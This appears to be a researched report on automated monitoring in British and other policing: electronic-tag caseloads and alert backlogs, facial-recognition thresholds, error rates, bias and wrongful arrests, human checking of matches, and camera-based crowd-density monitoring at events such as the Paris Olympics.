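*Watchdog sounds alarm on MoJ's tagging ambitions* (Dunton, 2026) reports that, on the day the audit appeared, the ministry said about 5,450 people were unmonitored. The difference of 3,450 between this figure and the 8,900 can't be taken as the number of clerical errors, because the ministry may have used the new definition. That definition also includes people with silent tags, who were never among the 8,900.

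HMPPS will tolerate at most 15% of people being unmonitored. In March, about 37,000 people were supposed to be wearing tags, counting the cases under review, and the 5,450 who were unmonitored made up just under 15% of them. But the 37,000 included orders that had already ended. Excluding those orders would raise the share, probably above the limit.

*Over 5,000 offenders in England and Wales did not receive electronic tags*, a UA.News article based on a Guardian report, gives a later estimate from the Institute for Government, a think tank. The institute estimated that between January and April 2026 more than 5,000 people, or 15% of everyone under a tagging order, had no tag fitted, and nearly 1,600 more wore tags that had sent nothing for two weeks. Together they make up about a fifth of those who should have been monitored. UA.News blames probation staff for not fitting the tags, although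 fitting them is Serco's job. The estimate was published in October but covers the start of the year, so it does not show that the problem grew after July.

The ministry has also changed what it includes in the published caseload. In June 2025 it stopped counting people as "tagged" and began counting those "assigned" equipment. In June 2026 it closed expired orders that were still open on the supplier's database, including some with equipment that had not communicated for more than 14 days. Solicitor News reports that this clean-up reduced the caseload from 28,687 in March to 27,847 at the end of June. The Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates' *Electronic monitoring in practice* uses the lower number to report growth of over 2,300 in a year. If the June 2025 count also included expired orders, the real growth was larger.

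By 30 September 2026 the caseload was 27,496, according to the Ministry of Justice. Someone whose tag has sent no signal for three weeks can still have equipment assigned to him, so neither this figure nor its recent decline shows how many people were actually being monitored.

### More alerts than people can read

Serco's staff have to check every alert the software produces. If each of 28,000 wearers set off one alert a day and each alert took five minutes to check, the work would take 2,333 hours a day, or about 292 eight-hour shifts.

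With 280 people on shift instead of 292, staff would clear 26,880 alerts each day and leave 1,120 for the next. After 30 days the backlog would be 33,600. Staff who took the alerts in order would reach each one about 30 hours late, although no equipment had failed and the centre was only 4% short of staff. Hiring the missing twelve people then would stop the backlog from growing, but clearing it would take still more people.

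The shortage might also never appear as a backlog, because the same 280 people could keep up by spending 12 seconds less on each alert. They would answer every alert on time and the performance figures would look fine, but they would be a little more likely to miss something.

The real volume in England and Wales is lower. The ministry estimates 530,000 to 3 million alerts a year, or roughly 1,450 to 8,200 a day. At five minutes per alert, these would need between 15 and 86 shifts a day. Software errors alone would cause roughly 16,000 to 300,000 false alerts a year, if the review's lowest and highest estimates are combined.

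In 2014 Paige St. John reported in the Los Angeles Times that Los Angeles County probation officers sometimes received as many as 1,000 alerts a day from electronic tags. Most concerned things like blocked signals and low batteries, and officers routinely ignored them, which mainly put the public at risk. In Wisconsin, unreliable alerts mainly put the wearers at risk. In 2013 the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism described people who had gone to jail after their tags lost the signal, though they said they had done nothing wrong. When its reporters returned to the subject in 2018, the state had roughly doubled its use of GPS tags, and the malfunctions and needless jailings had continued.

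### The report and the officer

Between 10% and 50% of alerts in England and Wales lead to a breach pack. The contract allows 29 to 53 hours for each pack. In April 2026, Serco sent 97% of its breach information to outside officials on time.

Packs that arrive on time can still be hard to use. Probation staff told the National Audit Office that the packs were often long and difficult to interpret, and that they found the time limits too generous. Police said the early information they received used to lack the detail needed to re-arrest someone, though this has improved. HMPPS planned to introduce new templates and quality standards in 2026. A short first page giving the condition, the time of the breach and the evidence for it would probably help a busy officer more than getting the same pack sooner.

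Who responds depends on why the person is wearing a tag. The police deal with people on court bail, the Home Office with those on immigration bail, and probation officers with most of the others. Police forces have no agreed way to prioritise breaches. Under national guidance, probation administrative staff should prompt the responsible officer if no outcome has been recorded after five days. Probation staff said they often responded late or not at all because they had too much other work.

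In the inspectors' sample, officials had raised and explored major violations with the tag wearer in only 46% of the relevant cases, LBC reports. The chief inspector of probation, Martin Jones, warned that tagging could create a "false sense of assurance". A victim who knows that her former partner wears a tag, for example, may reasonably believe that someone will act if he breaks his curfew.

Too few outcomes are recorded to judge how much of this inaction is justified. Of every 100 breach packs, at least 73 have no recorded outcome, so nobody can tell whether an officer investigated, gave a warning or never opened the file. Another 10 to 13 end in "no further action", and some of those decisions may be made because an arrest seems like a lot of work for little result. Police told the National Audit Office that courts often impose the same bail conditions again after a breach. The auditors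 could not check this because neither the ministry nor the courts service routinely analyses the data.

Faster alerts from tags would not solve these problems. HMPPS is developing a pilot that would link an offender's GPS tag to a device carried by his victim and send an alert if he came too close. Spain, Italy and Australia already use such technology. A warning could give the victim time to get away, but any other protection would require the police to respond within minutes, and they currently have no response target.

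### Which alerts to read first

The National Audit Office recommends that HMPPS consider handling alerts and breaches according to risk, while maintaining public protection. Its auditors found that staff at one police force often appeared to treat long gaps in the monitoring of high-risk offenders the same way as short gaps and technical faults. Officers who spend time on brief losses of signal have less time to look for a high-risk offender who has been missing for a week.

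The objection to sorting alerts is that many serious events could begin with one that looks trivial, such as a flat battery or a short absence from home. A rule that sorts alerts by type would put these near the bottom. Sorting by the wearer's record works better for people with a known history of violence, but it will miss someone whose first serious offence happens while he is on a tag for theft.

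Suppose a centre receives 8,000 alerts a day, of which eight come from people about to hurt someone. A sorting rule sets aside 60% of the alerts, which gives staff two and a half times as long for each of the rest. If the rule wrongly sets aside one dangerous alert in 20, the centre will lose about 146 a year. Without the rule, staff have to hurry through every alert. If they overlook one dangerous alert in ten, they will miss 292 a year. Sorting is safer as long as the extra time prevents more misses than the rule causes.

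These numbers are invented, and HMPPS does not have the real ones. To test a sorting rule, it would need to know which past alerts came before a serious offence and which did not, but most breach packs have no recorded outcome. The case for sorting is strong in principle, though it would be risky for HMPPS to adopt a strict rule before it has better records.

Some changes carry less risk. Correcting the software errors that cause false alerts does not require HMPPS to decide who is dangerous. HMPPS has also been developing a system that would tell wearers almost at once that they have broken a condition, so that someone who has lost track of the time can go home. This would do little about people who leave on purpose, but it could reduce the number of minor breaches and give officers more time for deliberate ones. HMPPS had paused work on the prototype until June 2026.

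Staff who sort alerts can put the apparently minor ones in a slower queue instead of deleting them, and check a random sample of that queue every day. If the sample often contains serious breaches, the sorting rule is wrong and staff can change it. Los Angeles had no such check when its officers ignored alerts because there were too many to read.

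## Automated identification and the officer who checks it

In electronic tagging, the order names the person to be monitored before the equipment reports anything. Police cameras, however, film strangers, and software has to work out from a face or a number plate whether any of them is on a watchlist. If the software picks the wrong man, everything the officer has read about him, including the offence and the warning that he may be violent, is about somebody else.

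### From a face to a score

The software finds the face in the picture, straightens it and scales it to a standard size. A neural network, a program trained on a huge number of labelled photographs, then turns the face into a *template*, a list of numbers, typically several hundred. No single number measures a simple feature such as the width of the nose. During training, developers adjust the network until two photographs of the same person usually give similar lists and photographs of different people usually don't.

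A common way to compare two templates is to scale each list of numbers to a standard length, multiply the lists number by number and add the results. With toy templates of two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) score 0.6. If the police set the threshold at 0.9, only the first pair would produce an alert.

Each supplier's software scores facial matches on its own scale. A score of 0.6 on the software that the Japanese firm NEC supplies to the Metropolitan Police (the Met) has no fixed equivalent on Essex Police's Corsight software, where a usual threshold is 55. Essex had said it would set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat ethnic groups equally. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from a test of NEC's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial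 recognition follow Essex Police trial*.

Two photographs of the same person rarely get a perfect similarity score, because light, angle, age and blur all affect it. Two brothers may score highly because they look alike. The Met compares each passing face with a watchlist of about 17,000 people, mostly from custody photographs, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Each passer-by therefore has about 17,000 chances to resemble someone on the list, and doubling its size would roughly double the number of false alerts.

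### What a lower threshold costs

*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a test by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. In the summer of 2022, 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras but also some police cadets, walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each. The laboratory later replayed the footage through Corsight's software with 180,000 custody photographs on the watchlist. It ran the footage once with the volunteers' own photographs on the list, to see how many volunteers the software would find, and once without them, to count the false alerts.

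| Threshold | Listed people detected | False alerts in the test | Expected rate of false alerts with 18,000 on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | Below 1 in 20,000 |

Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 50 of them are on a watchlist of 18,000. At a threshold of 55, the software finds about 45 of the 50 and produces about 18 false alerts. At a threshold of 45, it finds about 47 and produces about 120 false alerts, so the police would catch about two more people but have roughly 100 more false alerts to deal with.

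Essex Police set its facial recognition threshold at 55. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, had told it that lowering the threshold to 51 would find another 1.7% of wanted people, which was not necessarily worth the extra false alerts. He also advised against going above 55, because the police would miss more dangerous offenders.

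The detection rates probably overstate how well the software works on an ordinary street. The volunteers knew where the camera was and had been told not to look down at their phones while walking towards it, and every day of filming was sunny. When University of Cambridge researchers tested the same software at the same threshold of 55, it identified just over half of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. If that is closer to normal performance, the police miss many more people than the laboratory's 89% suggests.

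### Two trials with one false alert each

A short formula shows how much precision depends on the base rate:

precision = (W × d) ÷ (W × d + N × f)

W is the number of people from the watchlist who pass the camera, d is the share of them that the software detects, N is the number of other people who pass, and f is the false alert rate.

In a crowd of 300,000, a false alert rate of 1 in 30,000 gives 10 false alerts. If the crowd includes 100 wanted people and the software detects 90% of them, there are 90 correct alerts, and precision (the share of alerts that are correct) is 90 ÷ 100, or 90%. If it includes only one wanted person, the expected number of correct alerts is 0.9, and precision falls to 0.9 ÷ 10.9, or about 8%. An officer who learned to trust the system in the first crowd would be wrong to trust it in the second.

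Two recent London trials come close to this comparison. In one, the Met fixed cameras to street furniture in Croydon for six months. The cameras scanned 470,000 faces and produced one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). If each arrest followed its own correct alert, more than 99% of the alerts were correct.

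Carter (2026), in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*, reports that British Transport Police, which covers the railways, scanned more than half a million faces in London and also had one false alert, but made no arrests. If that was the only alert, precision was zero. The two forces may have used different watchlists and thresholds, so the base rate may not fully explain the difference in their results. But their false alert rates were almost the same, so a manager who looked only at those rates would have judged the trials equally successful.

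### Three million faces

The Met has the largest body of results. Between September 2024 and September 2025 it scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests and recorded 10 false alerts, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers did not stop four of the 10 people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of them. The Met counts a little over 2,000 alerts in its full annual report, which puts precision at about 99.5%.

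Most of these alerts did not lead to an arrest, and Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some were on the watchlist so that officers could check whether they were obeying a court order. In July 2025, for example, cameras in Lewisham identified a registered sex offender whom a court had banned from hiding his internet history. Officers found a private browsing application on his device, and he went to prison. An alert can therefore be correct even if its subject has done nothing new, and high precision does not determine who should be on the watchlist.

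The Met's false alert rate is also far lower than earlier tests suggest. Computer Weekly reported in 2023 that the National Physical Laboratory expected NEC's software to produce one false match per 6,000 people at a threshold of 0.6 and with a watchlist of 10,000 images. At that rate, scanning three million people would produce 500 false alerts, and the Met's longer watchlist would produce more. A stricter threshold would explain much of the gap. In the same test, the software made no false matches at 0.64 or above, even with 178,000 images, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Cameras may also count one person twice when somebody walks in front of him, but that could not explain a fiftyfold difference.

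If the Met kept false alerts low by setting a high threshold, it also missed more wanted people. Nobody knows how many, because a wanted person who walks past without triggering an alert leaves no record.

### What the High Court decided

Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, was walking near London Bridge in February 2024 when a camera matched him to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him, asked him to prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026). He says they held him for 30 minutes. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court.

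The claimants lost in April 2026. They had argued that the policy gave officers so much discretion over where to put cameras and whom to look for that it was not clear and foreseeable enough to meet human rights standards. The judges found the policy's limits materially different from those that the Court of Appeal had criticised in *Bridges*, an earlier case against South Wales Police. The policy allows live facial recognition only at crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security operations such as major events, or where intelligence suggests that a particular person is likely to appear. It also restricts who can go on a watchlist and requires senior officers to approve each deployment.

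The ruling contains little about accuracy. The judges stressed that they were not assessing the technology's merits as a policing tool, and they excluded expert reports on its reach and effectiveness. They examined a policy that the Met adopted in September 2024, seven months after officers stopped Thompson. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider discrimination. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions open. On the day of the judgment, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was planned. The Met has since expanded its use of the cameras, including at the approaches to a protest march in May.

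### Who gets the false alerts

Eight of the Met's 10 false alerts concerned Black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on how many of the passers-by were Black. If 40% were, about three times the Black share of London's population, and errors were unrelated to race, eight or more out of 10 would occur by chance about one time in 80. If half were Black, it would occur about one time in 18. The Met's claim therefore holds only if the crowds were close to half Black or the force used some other basis of comparison.

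The imbalance may come from the makeup of the Met's watchlist rather than from its software, though the effect on the person an officer stops would be the same either way. People tend to resemble others of the same sex, age and ethnicity, so a watchlist with many young Black men on it will produce more false alerts about young Black men.

The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's software and found large differences in false alerts between demographic groups at low thresholds. At a threshold of 50, with 18,000 people on the watchlist, it expected about one false alert for every 375 Black women who passed, while the College of Policing recommends a limit of one in 1,000. White women had no false alerts in the test at that threshold. The laboratory judged the software inequitable at 50 but equitable at 55, where the differences were no longer statistically significant. The evidence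 for equal treatment at 55 is weak because only three volunteers had false alerts.

The laboratory's averages also imply that one Black woman triggered five of the seven false alerts at that threshold, on half of her ten walks. The software was presumably matching her to the same lookalike or lookalikes each time. Even when the overall false alert rate is 1 in 5,700, a few people may face an even chance of a false alert every time they go shopping. The police could not easily prevent these repeated alerts without either storing an innocent person's face or removing the lookalike's photograph from the list.

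Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the sample. The Cambridge researchers called this unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the errors were random, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Essex Police's statement that neither of its studies found evidence of disproportionate false identification is therefore too favourable to the software. The researchers also found that the software correctly identified Black participants more often than others, so a white offender would have been more likely to go unnoticed.

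Essex stopped using the cameras while it looked into the results and started again in April 2026. Corsight has since claimed 57 arrests from 353,000 faces scanned, with no false matches.

### Searching with a bad photograph

An officer in the street can talk to the person the software picked out, but a detective who searches a database with a still from a security camera has only a name and a photograph. The still is often blurred, badly lit or taken from above. Reuters reports that police do not use such stills for the Met's live watchlist because the images are not accurate enough. Detectives do use them to search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs.

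The detective gets back a list of candidates. One setting limits how many top matches the software returns, and another sets how similar they must be (National Physical Laboratory, 2025). With 19 million photographs to search, the software can often find somebody who looks like the suspect, even when the suspect is not among them. A lower similarity threshold gives the detective more names and makes it more likely that all of them are wrong.

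In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the search was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. They ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced possible matches from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month, according to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

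The Met alone made 31,078 of these searches in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. If its searches followed the national pattern, the higher threshold would have cut the number with possible matches from about 17,400 a year to 4,350. Some of those 13,000 lost leads would have pointed to the right person, so the forces had reason to complain. But the percentages do not show how many, and a police force needs that number to judge how useful the lower threshold is.

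Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that, at one of the settings the National Physical Laboratory tested, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias only in late 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

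Better software may remove much of this trade-off. The Home Office has bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, in the laboratory's test, the new software found every person it should have and made no false matches for any group across a wide range of thresholds. It is unlikely to perform perfectly on blurred images of people wearing hoods.

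British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. By June 2026, campaigners were citing the case of a man police had wrongly arrested after a face match.

### Eleven American arrests

The best-documented wrongful arrests are American, and they began with database searches of this kind. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. They had searched a database using a still from the shop's security video, and the software returned his old driving licence photograph. Detectives put the photograph in a line-up, which they showed to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft. She picked him out, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

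The line-up only repeated the evidence from the face match. The software had picked Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a witness who compared him with the same video was likely to see the resemblance too. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone on a face match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer (2025), in the Washington Post investigation *Arrested by AI*, counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a face match. They concluded that basic police work, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos, could have cleared most of them before the arrest. Press reports have since added at least three more (Robert Dillon in Florida, Trevis Williams in New York and Angela Lipps in Tennessee), bringing the total to at least 11. The true number is probably higher, because no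 American authority keeps a count and a suspect who pleads guilty or never learns about the face search will not appear in any list.

The police already had evidence that should have ruled out Trevis Williams. A woman had described a man about five feet six inches tall and 160 pounds. Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier. Lipps spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota before her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time.

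Eleven cases in about seven years is a small number compared with how many searches American police have made in that time, and supporters of the technology can fairly say that mistaken eyewitnesses have put far more innocent people in prison. But the arrests were easy to prevent, so they are harder to excuse as an acceptable downside of a useful tool.

### Misread plates and old records

Number-plate readers usually need no similarity score, because the text they read either matches a listed plate or doesn't. Even if the software reads each character correctly 99.5% of the time, it gets all seven characters of a plate right only about 97% of the time (0.995⁷). Most misreadings are harmless because they produce a plate that nobody is looking for. Operators can also have the software discard readings it scores as doubtful, but a stricter setting misses more listed vehicles, as it does with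 faces.

In 2009 a camera on a San Francisco police car misread a 3 as a 7 on Denise Green's number plate. The misread number belonged to a grey truck, but Green was driving a dark red Lexus. The officers with the camera could not make out the plate in the photograph, so they radioed ahead. The sergeant who stopped her assumed they had checked the plate and did not read it himself, though he was driving behind her. Officers ordered her out at gunpoint and handcuffed her. The city later paid her $495,000.

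A correct plate reading can be just as dangerous if the list is out of date. In 2018 sheriff's deputies in California stopped Brian Hofer, a privacy campaigner, at gunpoint in a rental car. The police had recovered the car after it was reported stolen months earlier, but the record was still on the list. To catch the error, the deputies needed to call the rental company or the force that had entered the record, because looking at the plate again would only have confirmed the match.

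### Judging a match after seeing the answer

Green's sergeant could have caught the error by reading seven characters, but an officer who checks a face match has a harder task because people are bad at comparing strangers' faces. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) describes a test in which people were given lists of candidates from real passport software and asked to find the matching face, if there was one. Participants were wrong more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, did about 20 percentage points better than both.

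Seeing the software's answer first also changes how people judge a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, asked more than 300 volunteers to rate how likely pairs of photographs were to show the same person. Some pairs came with a label saying that a computer or another person had already judged them the same or different. The labels moved the volunteers' ratings by a full step on the scale. The volunteers could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as they could without labels, so they were still looking at the photographs. But they were readier to accept the answer on the label, whether it was attributed to a computer or a person.

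The software can still make its users more accurate. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) reports five experiments in which people received advice from a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. The advice raised their accuracy by 0.73 to 1.46 standard deviations, a large effect by the conventions of psychology. But they were still less accurate than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct answers and often accepted its mistakes, including on pairs of faces that people normally find easy.

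A defender of human checking could reply that police officers, unlike volunteers, have to answer for a bad stop. The evidence on officers is more mixed. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just Like I Thought'*, gave more than a hundred Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own judgement rather than following the system blindly, and explaining how the system had reached its recommendations made no difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments with 2,854 Dutch citizens and civil servants and found no sign that they followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's.

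Together, these studies suggest that people accept wrong answers from automated systems more because the answers seem plausible than because they place special trust in machines. This is still a problem in face matching, because the software is designed to select faces that resemble the suspect's, so even its wrong matches look plausible. An officer who already thinks a man looks suspicious will find such a match easy to believe.

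Fussey and Murray (2019) found the same problem on the street when they observed six of the Met's early trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The software produced 42 matches that they could assess. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26. They lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. The check removed many bad matches, but 14 of the 22 people stopped, nearly two-thirds, were the wrong person. The software has improved greatly since then and officers now see far fewer false alerts, but nobody has shown that they are any better at recognising the ones that remain.

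### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had eaten a bag of crisps and put the empty bag in his pocket. Omnilert software that scans the school's camera images for guns flagged him. Police officers arrived in several cars, pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. They searched him and found no weapon.

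At least two groups of people had looked at the alert before the police came. Omnilert's reviewers examined the image and sent it to the school district. The district's safety staff saw that there was no gun and cancelled the alert. But the principal, who had also received it, did not realise they had cancelled it. She reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, and he called the local station for support.

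Omnilert's reviewers missed the error, and the correct decision that followed did not stop the response. Omnilert said afterwards that its system had worked as intended, and the school superintendent pointed out that it was supposed to raise an alert for people to look at. That describes the software fairly, but it is a poor defence of how the alerts were handled. When an alert goes to several people at once, a cancellation needs to reach all of them, and each of them needs to know who decides whether to call the police.

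This matters more in a school than in a shopping street because few students ever carry a gun past a camera. Most gun alerts will probably be false, even if the software is very good. Staff must be ready to reject nearly all of them and still act within seconds on a real one.

### When checking helps

A check is most useful when the officer has information that the software did not use. Looking at the same two photographs again adds little, especially in a case like Thompson's, where his brother's picture did look like him. The height and weight in the New York case and the colour of Green's car were better evidence. A date of birth or an identity card can establish identity on the spot, but the innocent person then has to prove who he is, and British law generally does not require people to carry identification.

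Officers also often have more time than the machinery suggests. During the early part of the Croydon trial, the Met made an arrest every 34 minutes on average while the cameras were running, according to Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*. At that pace the officers weren't rushing through a queue, but they did have to act quickly because a person who has walked round the corner is hard to find again. A detective with a database match has days to check an alibi, which makes the American arrests less excusable than a mistaken stop in the street.

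The officer also has to be free to reject a match. Fussey and Murray described a presumption among officers in favour of stopping anyone the software had flagged. The Met's recent figures are more encouraging, because officers let four of the 10 falsely flagged people walk on. Supervisors can protect that freedom by treating reasonable rejections as a normal part of the job, even when the person turns out to have been wanted.

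A police force could measure how well its officers check automated matches. If supervisors occasionally slipped a known false match into the alerts during training or quiet periods, they would learn how often their officers accept one. They could also ask an officer to compare the two faces before seeing the score or the name, so that neither influences the officer's first opinion. Neither exercise needs new software, and either would give a better idea of the value of human review than a policy that merely requires it.

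## Crowd monitoring and remotely operated force

The danger in a crowd depends on how many people are in one place and how they are moving, and those in the middle can rarely see it or get out. Police and event organisers therefore use cameras to estimate *crowd density*, the number of people per square metre, and to warn staff before it becomes dangerous. Staff can't check these estimates by asking one person for a name, as an officer can with a doubtful face match.

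### How a camera counts a crowd

In a sparse crowd, software can count individual heads or bodies. Where bodies overlap, a neural network estimates how many people are in each small patch of the image. It is trained on photographs in which someone has marked every head. To turn a count into a density, the software also needs a measure of how much ground each part of the image covers, because a person 40 metres away takes up far fewer pixels than one just below the camera. This measure is calibrated for one camera position, so if someone knocks or turns the camera, the densities are wrong until technicians recalibrate it.

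A low camera captures the front rows and little of the people behind them, so it tends to undercount a crowd as it gets denser. At extreme densities, heads merge in the image, and developers have usually trained the software on few pictures of crowds that tight. France tested such software around the 2024 Olympics, and the official evaluation, Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025), describes most of these problems. The Paris police had mounted their cameras high up, and the software struggled to count tightly packed people. It also did worse when cameras were too close to show whole bodies, and it was much less effective at night, even with infrared. Technicians had adjusted the cameras in fine weather, and staff had to switch some of them off when heavy rain fell at the start of the Games.

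Organisers can count people as they enter and leave instead of counting a packed crowd. At the 2025 Kumbh Mela, a Hindu festival in the Indian city of Prayagraj, officials used AI to track the flow and density of people at various entrances, added up the figures and extrapolated from them, according to Gulf News' *India uses AI to stop stampedes at Kumbh Mela*. But small errors build up. Suppose 100,000 people enter an area and 90,000 leave. If the cameras miss 3% of those entering and none of those leaving, the system shows 7,000 people inside when there are 10,000. Even an accurate total would not show whether people were spread out or pressed against one barrier.

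### Why a warning can come too late

The number of people who pass through a gate each second depends on three things:

flow = density × speed × width

If a crowd of two people per square metre walks at 0.8 metres a second through a gate four metres wide, 2 × 0.8 × 4 = 6.4 people pass each second. If the crowd packs to five per square metre and slows to 0.1 metres a second, only 5 × 0.1 × 4 = 2 people pass each second. With five people arriving every second, the gate can keep up while the crowd moves freely, but once the crowd jams, the queue grows by three people a second, or 180 a minute.

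A camera that only counts people through the gate could miss dangerous crowding. Two people a second can pass through when the crowd is dense and slow, but also when the gate is nearly empty, with one person for every two square metres, walking at a metre a second. Staff also need to know the density or the speed.

Suppose the software raises an alert when the gate jams, the control room takes four minutes to confirm it, and stewards take six more to close the road that feeds the gate. By then another 1,800 people have joined the queue, enough to fill a four-metre lane for 90 metres at five people per square metre. Even if nobody else arrived, they would need 15 minutes to get through at the jammed rate, and the stewards could not easily reach the front to help. The effective measures, such as holding people back at a station or opening another exit, have to be taken early and upstream, so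 even an accurate alert may come too late to be useful if it is raised after the jam.

### An 18-second rhythm

Physicists have found a possible earlier sign in footage of the opening of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona, Spain, which they filmed in four different years (Gu, Guiselin and colleagues, 2025, *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*). More than 5,000 people gather in a square about 50 metres long and 20 wide. Average density rose steadily to almost six people per square metre by the opening, and reached nine in places.

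About 30 minutes before the opening, when the average density passed roughly four people per square metre, groups of hundreds of people abruptly began to drift together in small loops, each taking about 18 seconds. Nobody was leading them, and no music or signal had that rhythm. Such a group can weigh more than ten tonnes, so a person between it and a wall cannot push it back. Gu and colleagues explain the loops with a model in which the walls push the crowd back and friction with the ground acts partly sideways to its motion, so the crowd circles instead of rocking back and forth. The rhythm depends on the size of the space, and both halves circled faster when a security team split the crowd in two.

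The same circling appears in video from the Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, Germany, just before the fatal crush there in 2010. Density at that point was about eight people per square metre. The researchers propose that control rooms monitor live video for the rhythm. Software would detect it from the crowd's overall motion, which avoids the problem of counting heads, and the rhythm appears while people are still moving by less than the width of a body. It might also provide information that density cannot, because local density did not predict how fast people were moving in the packed Pamplona crowd.

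Nobody has yet shown that such an alarm would prevent a crush. The Pamplona crowd circled in every year studied, and all of those gatherings were safe, so an alarm based on the rhythm alone would also sound at safe festivals. It would warn that a crowd has entered a dangerous state, but somebody would still have to decide whether to stop a celebration while thousands of people waited for it to start. The researchers also had high, clear viewpoints in daylight, but flags and balloons still hid part of the square.

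### Paris: good counts, little to do

The French trial had a practical motive, since the national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them. A law of May 2023 allowed software to monitor large sporting and cultural gatherings for eight kinds of event, such as overcrowding, sudden crowd movement and people in forbidden areas. The software did not identify faces. SNCF, the Paris transport company RATP, the Paris police and the city of Cannes tried the software.

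| Operator and period | Overcrowding alerts | False alerts among them | Crowd-movement alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | 2 |
| RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 | 0 |
| SNCF, Olympics | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cannes, film festival | 0 | 0 | 0 |

About nine in ten of the overcrowding alerts from the Paris police and RATP were correct, which is respectable for a busy public place. But operators had often set the software to report only groups of more than ten people at densities above five per square metre, partly to spare staff from false alerts. In Pamplona, the circling began at about four people per square metre. Density there rose by about one person per square metre every 15 minutes, so an alert set at five would have come about 15 minutes later, halfway through the half-hour of warning. The comparison is loose, since a dozen people at a ticket barrier behave differently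 from a full square. RATP set the speed threshold for its crowd-movement alert so high that the alert never went off during the Olympics.

How much the software missed is mostly unknown, because operators rarely had anyone watch the same footage for comparison. A miss can also happen without any software error. After crowding problems at the Gare de Lyon in Paris on 30 July 2024, SNCF found that none of the cameras set to detect overcrowding had been pointed where they could see it. The Paris police dropped detection of fallen people, which would be very important in a crush, because it worked so badly in early tests. The software confused a person on the ground with any object of similar size.

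Cannes had the opposite problem during its film festival in May 2024. The software raised 37,194 alerts of all kinds. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go and look. Later trials in the city went better, after technicians raised the alert thresholds and staff chose lower, fixed cameras.

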